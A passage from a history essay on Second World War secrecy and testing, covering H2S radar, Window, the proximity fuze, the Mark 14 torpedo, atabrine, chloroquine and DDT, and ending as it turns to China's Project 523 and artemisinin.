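The H2S team answered that the klystron did not work well enough. Its output was 20 to 30 times weaker than the magnetron's, and in tests it detected a town at 10 miles, compared with 35 for the magnetron. The team also predicted that Germany would need two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar, and said that Germany might already be developing one. Churchill approved the magnetron for bombers on September 15, 1942. That month the Air Ministry also gave priority to a microwave set for patrol aircraft, which were likely to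 sink if shot down.

Bombers first used H2S on the night of January 30, 1943, over Hamburg. Three nights later a German night fighter shot down one of them near Rotterdam, and technicians recovered everything except the display. A committee on the "Rotterdam apparatus" met within the month. The Germans later connected a rebuilt set to their own display on top of an anti-aircraft tower in Berlin, and it showed a map of the city.

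The Germans took about seven months to put a microwave detector, Naxos, into service, and just over two years to introduce a night-fighter radar based on the magnetron. Only about 25 of those radars saw service before the surrender. The team's forecast was right, but luck helped. The German electronics industry had given up microwave research shortly before the crash and had no supply of the crystals that the receivers needed.

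Those seven months mattered in the Atlantic. Allied aircraft with microwave radar surprised U-boats through the spring and summer of 1943, and heavy losses in May forced the German navy to withdraw from the main convoy routes. The missed deadline may have helped, because if H2S had flown in October 1942 and Germany had captured a set just as quickly, then taken seven months again, U-boats would have had a microwave detector in about May 1943.

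For the bombers, the results are harder to judge. H2S gave a clear picture of Hamburg, with its river and docks, but was nearly useless over Berlin, where echoes from the huge city filled the screen. In the spring of 1944, intelligence about Naxos revived the argument, and some officers wanted to give up H2S so that German fighters could not home in on it. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison with the radar scientists, replied that losses had fallen from 4 to 2 percent of flights since Naxos appeared. But the drop coincided with a new display that warned crews of approaching fighters, and losses might have fallen further without Naxos, so the comparison does not show that Naxos was harmless.

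### Window

The other disputed British secret was Window, strips of foil-backed paper that bombers dropped in bundles. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its waves strongly, so a cloud of strips looks like a mass of aircraft and hides the real ones. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided the French coast and brought back parts of a Würzburg, the German radar that directed guns and fighters. Its wavelength was about 53 centimeters, so the strips had to be about 27 centimeters long. Copying Window would take no research, because anyone who picked up a strip could measure it.

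The Royal Air Force was ready to use Window in the spring of 1942, but Cherwell and Fighter Command asked for trials against British radar first. The trials showed that Window blinded British night fighters too. If Germany copied it, German bombers could return to British cities against much weaker defenses. Germany had meanwhile tested its own strips, called Düppel, and reached the same conclusion. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, banned further work for fear that the British would learn of it, so each government was protecting a secret that the other already had. The ban also held up research into how German radar might cope with such strips.

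The case for waiting grew weaker as the air war changed. By 1943 most German bombers were in Russia or the Mediterranean, while Britain was sending hundreds over Germany in a night. Britain therefore had more to gain than Germany if both sides blinded each other's radar. The new American night-fighter radar, which Window affected less, was also on its way to Britain. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the head of Fighter Command, accepted the risk to his own defenses. The chiefs of staff waited until the Allies had landed in Sicily, and Churchill approved Window in mid-July.

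British bombers first dropped Window, strips that jammed German radar, over Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943. Earlier raids on the city had lost about 6 percent of their aircraft. At that rate, the force that night would have lost about 47 aircraft, but it lost 12. The British returned three times in ten days.

| Night of | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
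| July 27 | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| July 29 | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| August 2 | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

A violent thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last night, but the trend also reflects how fast the defenders adapted. German fighters stopped relying on ground radar to guide them to individual bombers. Some hunted by the light of searchlights and fires, and others joined the stream of bombers and searched on their own. A new airborne radar used a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. The British could not examine one until July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake. By then Bomber Command had suffered its worst night of the war, losing 95 of 795 bombers on a raid against Nuremberg in March.

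Even so, the delay increased bomber losses. From January to April 1943, German defenses brought down 584 British bombers, about 4 percent of flights. At 2.8 percent, the average loss rate of the four Hamburg raids, they would have brought down about 409. The difference is 175 aircraft, with some 1,200 men aboard, in four months of a delay that lasted more than a year. This is probably an overestimate, since the Germans would have started adapting sooner.

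Germany retaliated, as Fighter Command had feared. German bombers dropped Düppel over Britain from October 1943 and during raids on London early in 1944, but there were too few of them to match the British bombing of Germany. The four British raids on Hamburg and two smaller American ones killed around 40,000 people, most of them civilians.

### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft gunners in 1940 had to set each shell to explode after a certain time, and a small error made it burst too far from the target to do damage. The proximity fuze removed the need for a setting. It sent out a continuous radio signal and picked up the reflection from an aircraft. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the reflection came back at a slightly different frequency. The two signals combined into a slow beat that grew stronger as the distance shrank. Once the beat was strong enough,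 it tripped an electronic switch and fired the detonator.

The Tizard mission had brought British fuze research to Washington too, but the British had worked on fuzes for rockets and bombs and thought one for gun shells could not be developed during the war. Firing subjected the fuze to 20,000 times the force of gravity, and the shell then spun about 500 times a second. The fuze, including its glass tubes and battery, had to fit in the space of a pint milk bottle.

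The job went to Section T, an NDRC group under the physicist Merle Tuve. Wartime reports in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* describe how it tested every part to failure. In late 1940 the staff dropped small radio tubes onto concrete and armor plate. They then made a gun out of gas pipe and fired shells straight up from a farmyard, so that the shells fell back into the field and the staff could see what had failed. In September 1941 they began firing complete fuzes at the Navy's proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia. Most went off too early, and the engineers traced much of the trouble to vibrations between two filaments in one of the tubes.

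On January 29, 1942, a batch of proximity fuzes was fired over water. After a five-mile flight, 52 percent went off correctly as they neared the surface, according to Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance immediately ordered pilot production.

Accepting a fuze that failed almost half the time was sensible because most failures only wasted a shell, and the older time fuzes wasted far more. The dangerous failure was a shell that exploded just after leaving the gun. To prevent this, Section T designed a small clock that kept the fuze from detonating the shell for the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The group waited until the clock was ready, in mid-1942, to plan a trial on a ship. Production, circuit design and testing overlapped, but sailors did not fire the fuze until it had its safety device.

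The Navy tested the proximity fuze on August 12, 1942, aboard the new cruiser *Cleveland* in Chesapeake Bay. About nine-tenths of the gun crews were recruits on their first ship. The Navy had set aside two days and three radio-controlled target planes, and the crews destroyed all three early on the first day with four shells. Howeth, who was on board, recalled that the result astonished officers who had seen how little anti-aircraft fire achieved in the Pacific. Three targets is a small sample, but the trial followed almost a year of firing complete fuzes on land.

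Testing continued once full production began in September. The Navy put the fuzes into shells at a depot in California and flew samples to Virginia every day for firing. The FDA later tested lots of penicillin in much the same way, but here the designers ran the tests themselves. Defense Media Network reports that Section T shut down several plants because their components were poor. Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, credits the program's success to having one group in charge from research to quality control, with naval officers involved throughout. He was a naval historian writing in the journal of the laboratory that Section T became, but the production figures support him. The cost of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945, and the services bought over 22 million.

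The tests still missed faults that appeared only in conditions nobody had reproduced. Batteries failed after a few months in tropical heat, and reflections from waves set off shells fired low over the sea. A safety device in the British version jammed when fired from British guns, which spun it more slowly than the testers had.

On January 5, 1943, the cruiser *Helena* became the first ship to shoot down an aircraft with the new shells. During that year the Navy's 5-inch guns fired about 9,100 rounds with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with time fuzes, and Howeth reports that the proximity fuzes scored 51 percent of the hits. That makes each proximity round about three times as effective as a time-fuzed one, the same ratio the Navy later drew from its action reports.

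### Keeping the fuze away from land

These successes were all at sea, where a dud sank. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, forbade using the fuze anywhere the enemy might recover one. Allen traces the ban to the Army Air Forces, whose leaders feared that Germany would copy the fuze and turn it on Allied bombers. By 1943 Germany had more enemy aircraft to shoot at than the Allies did. That imbalance had favored revealing Window, but it was a reason to hide the fuze, which would help the side with more targets.

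The Allies lifted the ban in stages. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, and the Combined Chiefs reluctantly allowed the fuze to be used in the city's defense. The British moved their guns to the coast to fire over the Channel. In the first week of the attacks the defenses destroyed 24 percent of the bombs they engaged, and in the last month 79 percent. The guns had also received new radar and aiming computers, so the improvement was not due to the fuze alone. The Allies sent the fuze to Antwerp that autumn and released it for general use in December. Artillery crews used it in the Battle of the Bulge to burst shells above German troops, whose foxholes no longer protected them.

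A fuze small enough for Army guns had been in production since September 1943, so the ban kept it off the battlefield for more than a year while soldiers fought in Italy and France. The benefit to the Allies depended on how fast Germany could have copied it. Germany took two years to copy the magnetron, which suggests that the danger was small. But German engineers had worked on proximity fuzes since the early 1930s and might have needed only a hint.

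They might not have needed to copy it. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, a caption on an amateur history site, says that Vannevar Bush had a jamming expert at Harvard attack the fuze in secret. Within two weeks the expert had a transmitter that set off shells about 4,000 feet from their targets. Bush reportedly kept this from the armed forces, fearing they would refuse to use the fuze. The source is weak, but a technical report in the Naval Historical Center's collection confirms that the Army's fuzes were vulnerable to countermeasures. If the story is true, Bush denied commanders a fact they needed to weigh the ban, because a recovered dud might have led to a jammer far sooner than to a copy.

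The Mark 14 torpedo shows what happened when the same Bureau of Ordnance kept a weapon secret and hardly tested it. Its exploder was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* reports that the Navy tested it live only twice before the war, both times in 1926, apparently because each shot destroyed an expensive torpedo and might sink the target. One shot worked and one failed, which is close to the fuze's 52 percent success rate, but two shots prove almost nothing. A torpedo that worked one time in ten would give the same result 18 percent of the time. The Navy also kept the exploder from most submarine crews until 1941. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or hit ships without exploding, and each fault made the next harder to find. The bureau accepted in August 1942 that they ran about ten feet too deep, after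 submariners had fired some through a net. Admiral Nimitz had the magnetic feature switched off on June 24, 1943, and crews then heard torpedoes hit hulls without exploding. Tests in Hawaii showed that a square hit jammed the firing pin, and a new pin reached the submarines that autumn, almost two years after Pearl Harbor. The Submarine Review defends the bureau by pointing to the better exploders developed later, but the manuals cited for them date from October 1944 onward.

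### Opening up radar

When the war ended, the government paid many of the Radiation Laboratory's staff to stay on for several months and write up what they had learned for publication. McGraw-Hill published the results in 28 volumes, starting in 1947. An industry that had grown up in secret, with many of its patents under secrecy orders, now had public textbooks on subjects from magnetrons and antennas to the crystals in receivers, detailed enough for an engineer at any company to build on.

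The secrets of radar and the fuze were released unevenly. Britain's Air Ministry stopped work on its shortest-wave bombing radar after the war for security reasons. The fuze's makers released an outline in September 1945 and a physics journal published a technical account in 1947, but The Submarine Review dates the fuze's full declassification to 1976. Radar had many more civilian uses than the fuze. Ships used it to avoid collisions, and airports used it to guide traffic. Loran, the Radiation Laboratory's long-range radio navigation system, served merchant ships for decades. Raytheon, which had made magnetrons for the war, used them to heat food in the first microwave ovens. Wartime crews testing the shortest waves had complained that clouds blocked the signal, and meteorologists used the same effect to track rain.

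## Atabrine, chloroquine and DDT: the wartime fight against malaria

Atabrine, the drug that did most to control malaria among Allied troops, had been on sale since 1932, whereas radar and the proximity fuze were new devices. Malaria is caused by parasites that mosquitoes carry from one person to another. Two species of parasite mattered most to the armies. *Plasmodium falciparum* can kill within days. *Plasmodium vivax* seldom kills, but it lies dormant in the liver and can bring the fever back months after a soldier has left the malarial area.

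In some campaigns, malaria hospitalized more soldiers than combat did. In Sicily, from July 9 to September 10, 1943, 21,482 American soldiers entered the hospital with malaria and 17,375 with wounds, according to the U.S. Army Medical Department's *Preventive Medicine in World War II* (1963). Malaria was worse in the Pacific, where a division that had fought in New Guinea or the Solomon Islands was useless for at least six months afterward because its men kept relapsing. *Post-infection symptoms in U.S. soldiers with malaria during the Second World War* (2026) reports that planners therefore expected to need at least three divisions, and possibly five, to keep one in contact with the enemy.

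### The loss of Java's quinine

The standard malaria drug was quinine, made from the bark of the cinchona tree. Java produced at least 90 percent of the world's supply, and Japan captured the island in March 1942. According to the American Chemical Society (2003), Secretary of Commerce Jesse Jones had been under orders to stockpile strategic materials, including medicines, but he thought quinine cost too much and refused to buy enough.

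Neil Hamilton Fairley, soon to be the Australian Army's director of medicine, went to Java just before it fell and bought about 120 tons of quinine. The quinine left on two ships, but neither reached Australia. Howie-Willis (2017), in *Australian malariology during World War II*, suspects sabotage. By mid-December 1942, 82 of every thousand soldiers at Milne Bay, in eastern New Guinea, were entering the hospital with malaria each week, a rate of more than four admissions per man per year.

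In April 1942 the War Production Board restricted American quinine to the treatment of malaria. In October an Army board calculated that the stocks would probably run out by the end of 1943. They never did, because the Army switched to another drug. By May 1944 it had enough quinine to last until early 1947.

### Fourteen thousand compounds

CMR began paying for malaria research in September 1941. It spent more than 20 percent of its budget on the search for antimalarial drugs, as Sampat reports in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (2022). The aim was a synthetic drug better than quinine or atabrine, the German synthetic that American firms had learned to make.

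Chemists made new compounds or took existing ones from company shelves, and a survey office at Johns Hopkins University gave each one a number. Laboratories first tried the compounds on birds, because human malaria parasites would not grow in ordinary laboratory animals. Compounds that worked in birds went on to toxicity tests in mammals. By Gross and Sampat's count, the program tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, or about one in 175. Coatney, a member of the board that coordinated the work, puts the number screened at 16,000 in *Pitfalls in a Discovery* (1962).

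Many of the compounds belonged to drug companies, which did not want competitors to see them. CMR set up categories of information that let a firm submit in confidence any compound in which it had a commercial interest. William Mansfield Clark, the chemist in charge of this part of the program, protected the firms' secrets more strictly than Bush and Richards wanted. Even so, the last companies did not accept the terms until November 1942, eleven months after Pearl Harbor. The arrangement eventually brought in compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions, many of which never signed a contract.

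Tests in birds could mislead researchers. After a sulfa drug prevented malaria in birds, they turned to a close relative, sulfamerazine, hoping it would prevent infection altogether in people. The Army tried it on troops in four regions in the spring of 1943. It failed to prevent infection and suppressed malaria less well than atabrine. But the New Guinea trial produced some of the best wartime evidence for atabrine, because the doctors there included men who took no drug.

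### How much atabrine to take

Soldiers disliked atabrine. It upset their stomachs and turned their skin yellow, and Japanese propaganda suggested that it caused impotence, according to the *Chloroquine Information Paper* (2005) from MIDRP, a US military research program on infectious diseases. Some Americans suspected that the German patent had deliberately misdescribed the drug. A National Research Council committee compared the American and German products in 1942 and found no significant difference, so the nausea came from atabrine itself.

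Some of the suspicion of atabrine was justified. *Psychiatric effects of malaria and anti-malarial drugs* collects early reports of patients who became delirious or hallucinated on the drug. The makers acknowledged a few cases in their literature but pointed out that malaria could also cause delirium, which made it hard to tell whether the drug or the disease was to blame. In the spring of 1942, Army planners assumed that quinine would have to meet at least half of their needs, because nobody knew whether taking atabrine for months would do lasting harm.

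No one knew the right dose of atabrine. In June 1941 the Army recommended 0.2 grams twice a week to suppress malaria, which means keeping an infected soldier well enough to fight. Doctors knew little about how much of the drug reached the blood or how long it stayed there. A team under James Shannon at Goldwater Memorial Hospital in New York set out to measure both, and Taggart, Earle and colleagues published the team's atabrine results after the war in *Studies on the Chemotherapy of the Human Malarias*. Atabrine collects in the body's tissues, so at first little of each dose remains in the blood to act on the parasites. Shannon addressed this with a loading dose, a large amount at the start of treatment that fills the tissues quickly.

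As a simplified example, suppose a soldier takes 0.1 grams of atabrine a day and his body gets rid of a tenth of what it holds each day. After *n* doses he has 1 − 0.9ⁿ grams in his body, which rises toward a limit of 1 gram. He has only 0.52 grams after a week and needs about three weeks to reach 90 percent of the limit. If he takes 0.2 grams a day for the first week, he has 1.04 grams at the end of it and can then continue on 0.1 grams a day.

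The Army's Armored Medical Research Laboratory at Fort Knox, Kentucky, recommended the same schedule: 0.1 grams twice a day for a week before troops entered a highly malarious area, then once a day. It had seen no toxic reactions at suppressive doses and noted that malaria had broken through in men taking 0.4 grams a week. The Army raised its recommended dose in two steps.

| Date | Standard atabrine schedule | Grams per week |
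|---|---|---|
| June 1941 | 0.2 g twice a week | 0.4 |
| August 1943 | 0.1 g six days a week | 0.6 |
| July 1944 | 0.1 g every day | 0.7 |

The Americal Division's experience fits this account. *Elimination Therapy for the Endemic Malarias* reports that the division's men received atabrine on Guadalcanal in early 1943, before the first increase, and still had 1.7 malaria attacks per man per year. In the New Guinea trial, 107 men took 0.6 grams of atabrine a week. Among the 51 men who took no drug, 22 percent caught falciparum malaria. At that rate, about 23 of the men on atabrine would have caught it, but none did. Of the men on atabrine, 33 later developed vivax malaria, but only after they stopped taking the tablets.

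### Fairley's trials at Cairns

Fairley wanted firmer evidence than field reports could give, because a soldier who fell ill might have received too small a dose or thrown his tablets away. In June 1943 the Australian Army opened a research unit for him at Cairns, in tropical Queensland. Howie-Willis counts 1,189 volunteers from the armed services. Fairley recruited them himself by visiting units and explaining the dangers and discomforts. *The War on Malaria* (Prosser, 2010) describes the research as top secret.

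The staff flew mosquito larvae in from New Guinea, raised them and infected the adults with malaria. The mosquitoes bit volunteers who were taking the drug under supervision. Doctors checked whether a man who felt well still carried parasites by transfusing 200 to 500 milliliters of his blood into a second volunteer and waiting to see whether that man fell ill. Some volunteers also made exhausting marches, went short of food and sleep, or endured extreme heat and cold, because commanders suspected atabrine would fail under the strain of combat. Fenner reports in *Sir Neil Hamilton Fairley (1891–1966)* that nobody died.

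Under all these conditions, a daily dose of Atabrine kept vivax malaria from causing symptoms and cured most falciparum infections. Howie-Willis gives the dose as 0.2 grams, but the tablet Fairley had soldiers take each day contained 0.1 grams. Ten grains of quinine a day, the amount the US Army had recommended in 1942, failed to suppress falciparum malaria from New Guinea. The Allies had spent a year worrying about the loss of quinine, although Atabrine, which they already had, worked better there.

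The trials also changed how the Australian Army explained its malaria cases. Since atabrine had worked when volunteers took every dose, a unit with many cases had probably not been taking it. New orders made the unit's commander, instead of its doctor, responsible for making sure each man swallowed his tablet. According to *The Deanes’ malarias and the antimalarial drugs in 1939 and the 1940s*, soldiers had to take atabrine daily in malarial areas and for four weeks after leaving. MacArthur imposed atabrine on American troops, and Lord Mountbatten adopted the Australian orders in Southeast Asia.

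Discipline could still break down. *Malaria During Special Forces Operations in the Indo-Pacific Region* describes Merrill's Marauders, an American infantry unit in Burma whose exhausted men gave up atabrine and insect repellent. The unit's medical officers believed that many of the men welcomed malaria. But it could be unfair to assume that a sick man had skipped his tablets. Researchers at Cairns later found some strains of falciparum that resisted atabrine, so a man could take every tablet and still get sick.

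Fenner reports that the malaria rate among Australian troops fell from 2,496 cases per thousand men a year early in the Papuan campaign to 740 in December 1943 and 26 in November 1944. The first figure exaggerates the fall because it annualizes the worst week of the fighting on Papua's north coast, in late January 1943, when 48 men per thousand entered the hospital (48 × 52 = 2,496). Measured from the December 1943 figure, the rate still fell by 96 percent in eleven months.

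Atabrine supplies changed along with the doses. They were critically short in early 1943 and became adequate only after the middle of the year. Mosquito control also improved, but slowly. Commanders in the Southwest Pacific asked for specialist malaria units in August 1943, but the Army did not have them ready to ship until June 1944. *Post-infection symptoms in U.S. soldiers* credits the American decline to both enforced atabrine and better mosquito control. But these other changes cannot explain the New Guinea trial or the Cairns results, where men on the right dose stayed well despite infected mosquitoes. The wartime gain came mainly from learning how to use an existing drug, producing enough of it and making soldiers take it.

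The gain was also limited because atabrine did not clear vivax parasites from the liver. Only 0.8 percent of the men in New Zealand's force had malaria in the field, but *War Surgery and Medicine*, part of the country's official war history, notes that many others had attacks after they stopped taking the tablets.

### Chloroquine: found, dropped and found again

The search for a better drug led to chloroquine, but too late for the war. According to Coatney's account, Hans Andersag had already synthesized it in 1934 at the Bayer laboratories in Elberfeld, Germany, under the name Resochin. In birds it worked as well as atabrine and was slightly more toxic. A doctor in Düsseldorf then gave it to four patients with syphilis of the brain, which doctors at the time treated by infecting patients with malaria. He reportedly found the drug as effective as atabrine but "too toxic for practical use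 in humans," though no record of the tests survives.

Four patients are far too few to settle such a question. If a side effect occurs in one patient in ten, about 66 percent of groups of four would show no cases, and a single bad reaction could make a useful drug look dangerous. The result also depends on the kind of test. In 1944, American researchers compared chloroquine with sontochin, a close relative that Bayer had developed in its place. Chloroquine was nine times as toxic as sontochin in dogs given a single oral dose, but four times less toxic in monkeys given repeated doses.

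Bayer also had a commercial reason to be cautious. It had launched atabrine only in 1932 and was struggling to sell it against Dutch quinine. A second drug that looked no more effective and slightly more dangerous would have been hard to market. By the end of 1939, German doctors had treated more than 1,100 malaria patients with sontochin, while chloroquine remained shelved.

The Americans also had a chance to find both drugs early. In 1939, the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York, Bayer's American partner, received instructions for making sontochin. Its chemists made some in October 1940, and by January 1941 an outside researcher had shown that it worked against malaria in canaries. Winthrop did not share that result with the government's program until late 1942, after the companies had accepted the confidentiality terms.

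The program then overlooked the compound. In January 1943 a panel of experts agreed that it deserved more work, but the panel's chairman later reviewed the data, mistook the compound for a member of a different chemical family, and wrote that it needed no further study. Nobody corrected the mistake, and the result stayed in the survey office's open files.

Sontochin reached the Americans a second time, through Tunisia. Bayer had shared it with a French company, and a French doctor, Jean Schneider, was testing it in Tunis when the Allies took the city in May 1943. Schneider gave the US Army 5,000 tablets and the records of the trials. MIDRP writes that the Allies captured the drug. Officials in Washington also believed this, because the tablets and Schneider's report had become separated in the Surgeon General's office. Chemists at the Rockefeller Institute worked out the drug's structure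 that September. Coatney recalls "havoc bordering on hysteria" when the malaria researchers learned in November that it was the Winthrop compound they had dropped ten months before.

Officials responded by giving the compound a new number and declaring all the biological data secret under the Espionage Act. Secrecy may have hidden the Allies' interest in the drug, but the Germans had invented it and knew far more about its effects in patients.

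Sontochin proved no better than atabrine in American trials, but it was useful as a clue to related compounds. The chemist Kenneth Blanchard had already urged the program to study this family, but it had shown no interest. In 1943 Blanchard pointed to a Winthrop patent that listed 23 such compounds, and the program asked the company to make more of them. One of these, chloroquine, was 2 to 12 times as active as atabrine in birds.

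Human trials of chloroquine nearly stalled in the fall of 1944, when doctors reported toxic reactions. The malaria board advised the Army and Navy to stop their studies until chemists had checked whether batches of the drug differed. The batches were identical, and smaller doses solved the problem. The American board had looked for the cause of a bad report instead of dropping the drug, as Bayer's chemists had done. Researchers then found that 0.3 grams once a week suppressed malaria, and about 700 men took it for three to four months in India and the Philippines. *Chloroquine, Quinacrine and Quinine in Vivax Malaria* compared it with the older drugs in inmates of Stateville prison in Illinois. By early 1946 doctors had observed more than 5,000 people on chloroquine.

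Company secrecy caused only part of the delay. Winthrop held back the canary result for almost two years, but a misread formula in the program's own files added most of another year. The Americans then took 25 months, starting in November 1943, to approve chloroquine. If the same work had begun in September 1941, when CMR started funding malaria research, the drug might have been ready around October 1943. That would have helped less than it seems, since the Army was just then learning to use atabrine properly. Still, a weekly tablet that did not discolor the skin would have been much easier to enforce than a daily one that turned men yellow.

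Civilians gained far more from chloroquine than soldiers did. The United States licensed it in 1949, and by the early 1950s it was the preferred treatment for malaria around the world. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment* estimates that people have taken well over 5 billion treatments. Some Brazilian programs put it in table salt. Resistant parasites have since made it useless against falciparum malaria in most countries. Doctors also found that years of high doses, which some patients take for arthritis, can damage the retina, a harm that a four-month trial in healthy soldiers could not have revealed.

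### DDT in wartime

Drugs kept infected soldiers able to serve, but only mosquito control could prevent bites. The main insecticide at the start of the war was pyrethrum, which is made from dried flowers. Nearly all of it came from Kenya, and by the spring of 1942 the supply was critically short. DDT was a synthetic replacement. Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss company Geigy, had discovered in 1939 that it killed insects. It was cheap, and one coat on a wall killed mosquitoes for months.

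In February 1943 an Agriculture Department laboratory in Orlando, Florida, reported that DDT was remarkably effective against the larvae of malaria mosquitoes. Researchers then ran field tests and toxicity studies at the same time. Large doses gave laboratory animals tremors and killed some of them, and DDT passed through the skin much more easily when dissolved in oil than as a dry powder. By September a National Research Council conference was satisfied enough to recommend several preparations, including a 5 percent solution in kerosene for spraying walls and oils and dusts containing no more than 10 percent DDT for breeding sites. But that same year officials refused to add methyl chloride to insecticide spray cans to stretch a scarce propellant, partly because methyl chloride was toxic.

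All the DDT produced in 1943 went into powder against lice, which spread typhus. Typhus can kill 10 to 40 percent of untreated patients, and that winter it broke out in Naples, a crowded city that the Allies had just captured. Teams at stations across the city blew insecticide powder into the clothing of more than a million people. The epidemic was over within months, and DDT became famous for stopping it. Some of the credit belongs to the speed of the dusting and to other powders, which the first teams used because DDT was scarce.

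The Army learned to spread DDT from the air to kill mosquitoes. In Panama, planes sprayed 0.4 pounds per acre over jungle and cut the number of adult malaria mosquitoes by more than 90 percent. The Army quadrupled its estimate of how much DDT it needed in March 1944 and doubled it again in May. That summer, crews sprayed in every region where mosquitoes spread serious disease, often with improvised equipment.

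The wartime decision to use DDT was defensible given what officials knew. A person in Naples was dusted with a small amount of powder a few times, and without it risked catching typhus, which could kill them within two weeks. Any slow illness that DDT later turned out to cause would have had to be both common and severe to outweigh the typhus that DDT prevented. People would certainly have died if officials had waited several years for long-term studies.

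### DDT on the open market

Stores began selling DDT to the American public in August 1945. The War Production Board had kept it off the civilian market because the armed forces needed it, and lifted the controls when they no longer did. No agency had to find that DDT was safe for lifelong use, although a month earlier Congress had required the government to test every batch of penicillin. The federal insecticide law dated from 1910 and dealt mainly with false labels and adulterated products. A 1947 law made manufacturers register their insecticides, but until 1964 a company could insist on registration over the Agriculture Department's objections.

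Government scientists had already raised doubts. FDA researchers found that DDT built up in the body fat of dogs and passed into their milk. Entomologists worried that it would kill bees and the insects that eat crop pests. In 1946 Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins of the Fish and Wildlife Service reported that spraying had killed fish, crabs and birds, and urged people to use as little as possible. These warnings showed that DDT lasted and accumulated, though not that it harmed people at ordinary doses. Its persistence and accumulation mattered far more for a product in daily use than for a few wartime dustings.

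Civilian use of DDT changed both the exposure and the benefit. Farmers sprayed the same fields year after year, and people who had never been at risk of typhus or malaria ate the residue for decades. In return they got cheaper crops and fewer flies. The Army's first allocation for mosquito control, in April 1944, was 50,000 pounds, while Americans used about 80 million pounds in 1959, the peak year. That would cover 200 million acres, an area larger than Texas, at the rate the planes had used in Panama.

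Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made DDT's damage to wildlife a public issue in 1962. Researchers later found that a breakdown product of DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles, falcons and other birds of prey. The Environmental Protection Agency canceled almost all American uses of DDT in 1972, with an exception for public health. A treaty adopted in Stockholm in 2001 restricted DDT worldwide but still allows countries to use it against insects that carry disease.

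Malaria specialists fought for that exemption. They point out that spraying the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, takes little DDT compared with farming, and that most of it stays indoors. DDT and chloroquine were the main tools of the World Health Organization's malaria eradication program in the 1950s and 1960s. In Sri Lanka, reported malaria cases fell from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped routine spraying, and by 1969 there were more than 500,000 cases a year. Defenders of DDT argue that officials and donors in rich countries, which had already eliminated malaria, later discouraged poorer countries from using a cheap insecticide that saved lives.

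Critics reply that mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in many places, partly because of farm spraying, and that families in sprayed houses absorb much more of it than other people. Sri Lanka stopped spraying years before the American ban because its program seemed to have succeeded. But the objection to farm use supports the defenders' case, since farm spraying made DDT less useful against malaria.

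South Africa replaced DDT with newer insecticides in 1996, and a mosquito that resisted them soon returned. Malaria cases passed 60,000 in 2000, the country went back to DDT that year, and cases fell steeply. The fall can't be attributed to DDT alone, because in 2001 the worst-affected province also began treating patients with a drug combination containing artemisinin, which had come out of a secret Chinese military program.

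## Project 523: China's secret search for a malaria drug

Project 523, the Chinese program that produced artemisinin, was named for the date of its founding meeting, May 23, 1967. Chloroquine, the main product of the American wartime search, began to fail against falciparum malaria in Southeast Asia in the early 1960s. According to *Discovery and development of artemisinin* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), the North Vietnamese army had far more sick soldiers than wounded ones for nearly all of the period from 1961 to 1968, and most of the sick had malaria.

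North Vietnam could not develop a new drug itself, so it asked China. The review *Artemisinin Antimalarials* dates the request to May 1967, but Chinese accounts put it in 1964. The earlier date is more likely, because Chinese researchers had spent almost two years studying malaria in Vietnam before the project's founding meeting (Li and Zhang, *Artemisinin: From Traditional Chinese Medicine to Global Antimalarial Drug*, 2019). China also had about 10 million malaria cases a year. Mao Zedong reportedly answered, "Solving your problem is also solving ours" (Yan, *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China*).

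The army's logistics department and the national science commission ran the program from an office in a military medical academy. A three-year plan divided the work among groups for synthetic drugs, Chinese medicine, insect repellents and prevention in the field. More than sixty research organizations and about 500 scientists eventually took part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artemisinin's Rocky Road to Globalization*.

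By 1967, the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within China, had stopped most of the country's research. Project 523 continued because it was a military assignment, but its scientists were not entirely safe. Faurant (2011), in *From bark to weed*, writes that they carried samples in small, inconspicuous flasks and kept their records in old books because they feared the militant Red Guards would denounce them. The turmoil probably also delayed the discovery. The 1967 plan already listed qinghao, or sweet wormwood, fifth among the folk remedies to study, but one of the researchers responsible later recalled that political campaigns had removed him and the plan's author from their work before they got to the plant.

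### From 2,000 recipes to sample 191

By 1969 the program had screened thousands of substances without finding a usable drug. That January its leaders recruited the Institute of Chinese Materia Medica in Beijing, which put Tu Youyou in charge of its malaria group. Tu had trained in both modern pharmacy and traditional medicine. In three months she collected more than 2,000 recipes from old books and practicing doctors and circulated 640 of them in a booklet.

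Tu's group started with a pepper extract that suppressed 84 percent of the parasites in infected mice but only eased the symptoms of patients on the southern island of Hainan. In 1970, a qinghao extract suppressed 68 percent of the parasites in mice. An arsenic mineral suppressed 100 percent but was too poisonous to use. When the group tested qinghao again in 1971, it suppressed 12 percent and then 40 percent.

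The institute had asked to leave the program that May, which was reasonable given the results by then, but the Ministry of Health refused.

Tu then went back to a fourth-century handbook by the physician Ge Hong, whose recipe was to soak a handful of qinghao in water, wring it out and drink the juice. Most herbal recipes called for boiling. Tu suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient and switched to ether, a solvent that boils at about 35°C. The group also removed the acidic part of the extract, which was toxic and did nothing against malaria. On October 4, 1971, the resulting sample, number 191, cleared the parasites from infected mice. It also worked in monkeys that winter.

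The choice of ether probably mattered, as well as the low temperature. Artemisinin does not dissolve in water, and Tu (2015) reports in her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin*, that qinghao extracts made with other solvents did much worse.

### Testing the extract on the staff

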